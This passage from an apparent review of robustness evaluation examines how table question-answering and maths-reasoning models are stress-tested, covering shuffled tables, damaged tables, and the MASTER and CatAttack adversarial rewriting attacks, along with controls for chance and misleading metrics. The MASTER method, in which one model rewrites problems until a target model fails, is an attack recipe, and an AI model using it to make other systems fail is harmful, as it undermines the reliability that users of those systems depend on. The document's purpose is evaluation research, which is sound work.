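For FREB-TQA, two people answered 200 altered questions and gave the recorded answer 92.5% and 93.5% of the time. Many of their mistakes were missing minus signs. Dutta and colleagues began with 3,891 damaged tables and used Claude Opus 4.5 to reject all but 640. Five people then rejected a fifth of those, so the automatic check would not have been enough on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have favoured tables that Claude models can read, giving Opus 4.6 a small advantage.

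Tests that change the order of a table also have to leave out questions about order, and studies differ in how strictly they filter them. Zhou and colleagues used a list of words to remove about 10% of the questions from WikiTableQuestions, while Dong and colleagues removed 3.0% in their permutation attacks. Zhao and colleagues removed only questions about a fixed position, such as which region is listed last.

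This may explain why the studies disagree. In RobuT, every model except TableFormer lost more accuracy from shuffled rows than from shuffled columns. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, as did Dong and colleagues. If RobuT still contains questions about what comes "next" or "before", shuffling the rows changes some of the right answers and makes the models look less robust than they are. But Zhou and colleagues also limited their shuffling test to questions with the answer in a single cell, which could also explain the difference.

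### Separating an attack from chance

CatAttack's reported tripling of errors is hard to interpret because an attack that makes many attempts will sometimes succeed by luck. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*.

The MASTER attack uses one language model to rewrite a maths problem and another to check that the meaning is the same and the target model's answer is wrong. It makes up to 15 attempts per problem and counts as successful if any of them works. People examined 120 of the successful rewrites and judged 117 valid, whereas only roughly 60% of CatAttack's problems kept their meaning.

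As a control, Hou and colleagues gave the target the original problem as many times as MASTER had tried it. The table shows how often the target failed at least once, counting only problems it had originally solved:

| Target and problems | Original problem repeated | MASTER |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school problems | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harder problems | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, grade-school problems | 39.3% | 61.7% |
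| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, harder problems | 42.0% | 62.7% |

Repetition alone was enough to cause most of the failures. The rewriting added between 10 and 26 points.

Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the figures for MASTER are from the main experiment, which used a temperature of 0, while the repeated runs used 0.6. At 0, repeating the problem would have caused few failures. A better control would use the same temperature and number of rewrites, but with harmless rewordings not chosen for their effect.

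Hou and colleagues also retested each model five times on the rewrites that had fooled it. On grade-school problems, Llama-3.2-1B answered 47.1% correctly and R1-Distill-Llama-8B 54.4%. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses are reproducible, and a failure rate of around half is high. But to tell how much the rewriting contributed, we would also need to know how often the models solve the original versions of these problems. If they solve 90% of the originals, the rewriting caused most of the failures, but if they solve 55%, it caused almost none.

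The number of tries can also change which test looks harder. In the main comparison, MASTER made Llama-3.2-1B fail on 94.0% of problems, compared with 78.7% for GSM-Plus, a fixed collection of altered problems. When Hou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tries, the failure rate on GSM-Plus rose to 96.7%. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM-Plus reached 84.0%, compared with 61.7% for MASTER.

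Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of control to test a remedy. They had Qwen Plus inspect each faulty table five times and combined the errors it found. The combined inspections found every error in 58.9% of cases when the rows stayed in the same order and in 78.7% when each inspection used a different order. Both versions used five inspections, so the 20-point gain came from the shuffling. The accuracy of the final answers rose from 60.7% to 64.9%, a gain too small to rule out chance.

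### What a pass or a fail proves

A failure that persists under these controls shows that the model doesn't reliably do what the question requires, but a pass proves much less. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't confirm that there is none, because nobody can test every possible change. This limit applies to the other tests described here too.

Average accuracy can also hide failures. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled columns in the earlier tests on TAPAS, its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but it got 13.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. The average matters to everyday users, but an attacker is interested in the questions the model can be made to answer incorrectly, which union accuracy measures.

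Ratios can also make a model look less robust when it has improved. Dutta and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on damaged tables divided by accuracy on the originals. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to find and repair damage, and its accuracy rose from 30.4% to 39.1% on damaged tables and from 32.6% to 55.9% on originals. Because accuracy rose more on the originals, its robustness fell from 93% to 70%.

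A model can also pass by taking the wrong steps, like the program that finds the athlete's last win by looking for the longest time. Similarly, Gu and colleagues saw models using code apply routine cleaning, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without identifying the problem. This works when dropping the row is the right repair. o4-mini got 67.6% of those cases right, but only 44.8% of those where it had to work out the correct value from other cells.

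Results need particular caution when a model has been trained on the same kinds of changes that the test uses. Zhao and colleagues used language models to generate training examples for the kinds of changes in RobuT. Training on these examples raised TAPEX's accuracy from 44.3% to 50.0% on tables with abbreviated column names, but lowered it from 57.3% to 55.3% on unaltered questions. Hou and colleagues trained a Llama model on MASTER's rewrites, and MASTER's success rate against it fell from 64.0% to 50.7%. Neither result shows that the models would resist a new kind of change, and the reading model that Jia and Liang retrained failed to do so. A sounder test would keep at least one kind of change out of the training data.

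Reasoning models also write out their steps, which can show where an answer went wrong. In one of MASTER's problems, Kylar buys 16 glasses and a $10 vase, and the model must find the cost of the glasses alone. Llama-3-8B correctly calculated $64, then added the vase and answered $74. Other mistakes are easy to miss in a long response. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses a language model to check each response against the table, looking only for values copied wrongly or left out.

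A written explanation can match the table without being the reason for the answer. Model A could write that Norway has 9 gold medals, more than any other nation, and still have chosen Norway because it was in the top row. RobuT, FREB-TQA and RADAR score only the final answer, so they can't detect this directly. A more direct test is to change Japan's gold medals to 12, so that Japan has the most. If the model still answers "Norway", the comparison it wrote down did not determine its answer. A program that a computer runs is better evidence because its steps produce the answer, but it doesn't show which words or cells led the model to write that program.
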